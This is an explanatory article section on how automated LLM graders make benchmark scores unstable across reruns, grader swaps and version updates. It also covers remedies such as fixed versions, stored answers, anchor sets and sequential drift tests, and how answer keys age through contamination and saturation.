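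Ayyagari separated the two sources by drawing new random samples of the questions, the runs, or both. With Gemini as the grader, the data could not separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems on Arena-Hard. A perfectly consistent grader would also have left six pairs unresolved, while varying only the runs left three. Across seven combinations of grader and benchmark, adding rerun noise to the uncertainty about questions left at most one more pair unresolved. A tester who wants a more certain ranking should therefore add questions before adding reruns.

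Rerunning the grader can still change a ranking when two systems are nearly tied. Haiku's verdicts almost never changed between runs, yet its top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs of runs because two systems were nearly tied for fifth place. Averaging also can't reduce the noise when a decision about one answer depends on a single mark.

Ayyagari did not isolate the causes, but earlier research suggests one. Computers round as they add, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the grader picks, and this can change the rest of its reasoning.

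### A grader from another company

Replacing the grader can change the results far more than rerunning it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems. People had already voted on these pairs. Three runs of the same grader gave identical verdicts on 81% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rankings of the systems each had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with the ranking from human votes, but GPT-6 Luna's had only 0.17.

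A tester who doesn't have the votes might check one grader's conclusions against a second grader's. On the 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion every time and matched people on 22. Haiku and Luna agreed on only eight pairs and matched people on seven of them. Keeping only the shared conclusions removed most of Luna's mistakes but also most of Haiku's correct conclusions, and the tester couldn't have known which grader was at fault.

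Some broad findings hold when the grader is replaced. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports nine results about how benchmarks relate to one another, and all nine held when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen3-30B as the grader. This was a limited test, since the second grader rescored only four of the 56 benchmarks.

### Three ways a new version can change the scores

Even a new version of the same model can behave like a different rater. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader's score for an answer x as

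s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) stands for the grader's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each quality, and b for its general leniency. The function g turns the result into a mark. A new version can change b, which shifts the origin of the scale. It can change w, which changes the order of the answers. Or g can become so flat that different answers get the same mark, and the scale loses resolution. Here is an invented example with five answers marked out of 10:

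| Answer | Old version | Shifted origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The averages don't reliably show how the scores changed. Changing the order leaves the average at 5, while shifting the origin or losing resolution raises it to 6.

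Subtracting one point fully corrects the shifted origin, but no such rule can correct the changed order. Suppose the old version gave a 5 both to a novel proposal with weak evidence and to a dull one with strong evidence, and the new version gives evidence more weight. It might give them a 4 and a 6, and no rule based only on the old 5 can predict both. With lost resolution, a new 6 could correspond to any old mark from 3 to 7, so no rule can recover the old mark.

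Zhang and Yang measured these changes in three pairs of downloadable models that marked proposals for machine-learning research. The Qwen and Gemma versions marked 220 proposals, and the Mistral versions marked 300. The average change is given in standard deviations of the marks.

| Old and new version | Average change | Kendall's τ between versions | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs tied under the new version |
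|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Part of the turnover would occur even without a version change, because these graders chose words partly at random. Beyond the turnover between two runs of the same version, changing the version replaced another 12% of the top group for Qwen, 35% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

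The change in Qwen's marks was mostly a constant shift. Even so, the best linear conversion from old marks to new ones reduced the spread of the individual changes by less than 8%, so a tester could correct Qwen's average but not its mark for a particular proposal.

Gemma's average mark changed little between versions, but its marks for the weakest and strongest proposals changed a lot. The new version marked the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the highest-rated ones 0.43 higher. This may well be an improvement, since Gemma 4's marks followed the reviewers' judgments of soundness more closely than the other five models' marks did. Even so, switching to a better grader can make old and new scores impossible to compare.

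Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread, and when the model reviewed a set of programs, its marks did not bunch together. A tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new version was somewhat more generous.

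### Essays and conference papers

Sunkavalli's essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000:

| Older and newer grader | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

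All five changes in severity were too large to be chance. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay level. It is hard to predict whether a new grader will be stricter or more lenient. Severity moved in opposite directions across successive versions of Sonnet, and in Zhang and Yang's study GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while the larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the smaller one.

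Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much larger changes in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 placed 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed 10% there. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. Rerunning the same version on a sample of up to 24 papers moved at most five across the line between accept and reject.

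Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not bring their acceptance rates close to that figure: on a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Guo also had each version rate critiques written by the other, with all scores removed. For Opus, switching to the later version's critiques alone lowered the share of submissions accepted by 35 points, so much of the change arose before the model chose a rating.

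The order of the papers was more stable than the ratings. When each Opus version estimated where 57 papers ranked among all submissions, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If each version accepted its own top 30%, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. Guo concludes that a conference must check any acceptance threshold against human decisions for each new version. ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, so we don't yet know whether either version predicts them.

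### Charts that span several grader versions

If the grader changes between two points on a progress chart, the gap between them includes the effect of that change. Suppose a writing system scored 560 in spring with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, and its successor scored 500 in autumn with Sonnet 4.6. The chart would show a 60-point drop. But if the 133-point shift on Sunkavalli's essays applies to these answers, the successor is about 73 points better.

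That correction assumes that the new version of the grader shifts every score by the same amount. If the new version weighs qualities differently, the shift depends on the kind of answers each system writes, so one number can't correct every point on the chart. If the new version is less able to tell better answers from worse ones, its scores will lie close together even when the systems differ, and the flat stretch on the chart may look like a slowdown in progress.

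Comparisons are safer between systems that the same version of the grader marked, because a shift common to both scores cancels out. The tester could also link the two stretches of the chart by having the new version mark an old system's answers, but errors accumulate over successive links. If each link has an independent error of 7 points, four links together have an error of 14 points.

### Fixed versions and stored answers

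The simplest precaution is to keep using one version and report it with the prompt and settings. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for automated grading, records all of these for every run. But these records don't let anyone rerun a model that the company has since changed or withdrawn. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro but had to drop the comparison when the older one became unavailable on the platform.

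A tester can keep a downloadable model indefinitely. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies the exact files of its open graders with a digital fingerprint and publishes every prediction, but warns that its one hosted grader's results may not be exactly reproducible. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) leaves out hosted graders, mainly for this reason. But a fixed grader becomes outdated as the systems it grades improve, and an outdated grader noticeably lowered the reliability of Anand's panel.

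Most testers eventually have to change graders, and they can prepare by storing the systems' answers as well as their scores. The new grader can then score the old answers, which puts all the scores on one scale even if the systems' ranking changes. Without the answers, the tester would have to rerun the old systems, some of which may no longer be available. Rescoring costs as much as the original scoring, which is expensive for large benchmarks or long agent tasks.

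### Rescoring an anchor set

An anchor set is a cheaper check. The tester chooses a fixed set of answers that range from poor to excellent, has people mark them, and keeps the old grader's marks for each one. When a new version arrives, it marks the same answers before it marks anything that counts. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and had each version mark them several times, which takes roughly 200 requests in all. They propose three tests:

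| Test, in this order | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the answers get the same mark, or sound and flawed answers get nearly the same marks | Don't use the new version |
| Order | The two versions rank the answers less alike than two runs of either version do | Rescore all the answers or keep the old version |
| Origin | More than 10% of the answers land on the other side of the pass mark | Recalibrate |

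The second test needs some tolerance because, applied literally, it would rule out recalibration even for Qwen. The τ between the two Qwen versions is 0.61, lower than the τ between two runs of the same version (0.68 for one and 0.70 for the other). Given enough answers, almost any two models will fail the literal test. Zhang and Yang settled on their thresholds after seeing much of their data, although the thresholds led to sensible recommendations for two later pairs of models.

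Anchors can be misleading if they don't resemble the other answers. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on 220 other proposals. Switching between the two changed the pass/fail result for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the other proposals, and recalibration reduced the 33% only to 19%. For the Gemma pair, the old version had given every anchor a mark between 6 and 8. The line fitted to this narrow range was far too steep, and using it made the error many times larger.

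Anchors work well when a new grader mainly shifts all scores up or down by a similar amount. Sunkavalli simulated a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 as the grader for a group of students whose writing had not changed, which produced a false decline of 133 points. Anchoring each version to 100 human-marked essays reduced that decline to almost zero on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points in any one application. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the 19-point change in Opus needed about 100.

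The main expense is people's time to mark the anchors. Sunkavalli's audit made 110,571 requests for about $460 in total. At the same average price, having a machine mark 100 essays three times would cost about $1.25.

### Telling a change in the system from a change in the grader

When a company monitors its product with an automated grader, a drop in the average mark could mean that the product has got worse or that the grader has become stricter, perhaps without any announcement. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tells the two apart using anchors, a set of 200 answers marked by humans. A cheap grader marks every new answer and a stronger one marks about 30% of them. After every fifth answer, the stronger grader also marks one anchor. The anchors never change, so a change in the product can't affect their marks.

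Checking the anchors continuously requires a statistical test that allows for repeated checks. An ordinary test set to a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. When Li ran an ordinary test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and works like a gambler's stake. Each anchor serves as a bet that the grader has moved in a certain direction relative to the human marks. The score grows if the new mark supports the bet and shrinks if it doesn't. While the grader stays the same, the bets are fair, so the expected score remains 1 and the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the tester checks. Five qualities and two directions make ten such scores, so the chance that any of them reaches 100 and raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

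The method also runs a similar test on the marks of the new answers. If only that test signals a change, the method attributes the change to the product. If the test on the anchors signals a change first, or within 300 answers after the other test does, the method attributes the change to the grader.

Li tested this method on marks for chatbot replies and for summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash secretly replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, marks changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the replacement in all 60 simulated streams of replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change in marks to the grader in 110 of 120 streams of replies and in all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the product.

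The median delay in detecting the secret replacement was about 500 answers or more, and the monitoring cost about two-thirds as much as having the strong grader mark everything. Using fewer anchors to save money can cause the method to mistake changes in the grader for changes in the product. In a test with an artificial shift in the marks, using 50 anchors at a rate of one per 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader changes to the product.

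The method also has limits. If the product and the grader change together, it detects only the change in the grader, and the tester has to recalibrate before checking whether the product has declined. It can't detect a new grader preference that affects only kinds of answers missing from the anchor set. If people's standards change, the old human marks become a poor reference.

### How an answer key ages

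A fixed key avoids these problems. If a tester stores the letters or numbers that a system gave, the same key will produce the same score ten years later, and no company can withdraw the key. Testers sometimes correct a key, as the experts who revised Humanity's Last Exam did, but anyone with the stored answers can apply both keys in seconds and see which items changed. Answer matching avoids only some of these problems, because the reference answer stays fixed but the model that compares responses with it may be replaced.

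A score can change meaning even when the scoring rule stays the same. Questions and their answers spread across the internet, and later systems may learn them in training. If a system could answer 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random tenth, it scores 0.9 × 70% + 10%, or 73%. Rescoring its answers can't reveal the problem, because every point was awarded correctly under the key. The tester needs new questions of similar difficulty that no system has seen.

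Saturation also shrinks the score gain that a given improvement in ability produces. Under the Rasch model, an improvement of two logits raises a score of 50% to 88%, but a score of 98% only to 99.7%. Scores can therefore level off near the top while the systems improve as fast as before.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that developers show a benchmark's version next to its name wherever they cite it, and plan for its retirement when they create it. As with a new grader, a tester who replaces an old benchmark has to link the two scales, here by testing some of the same systems on both sets of questions.
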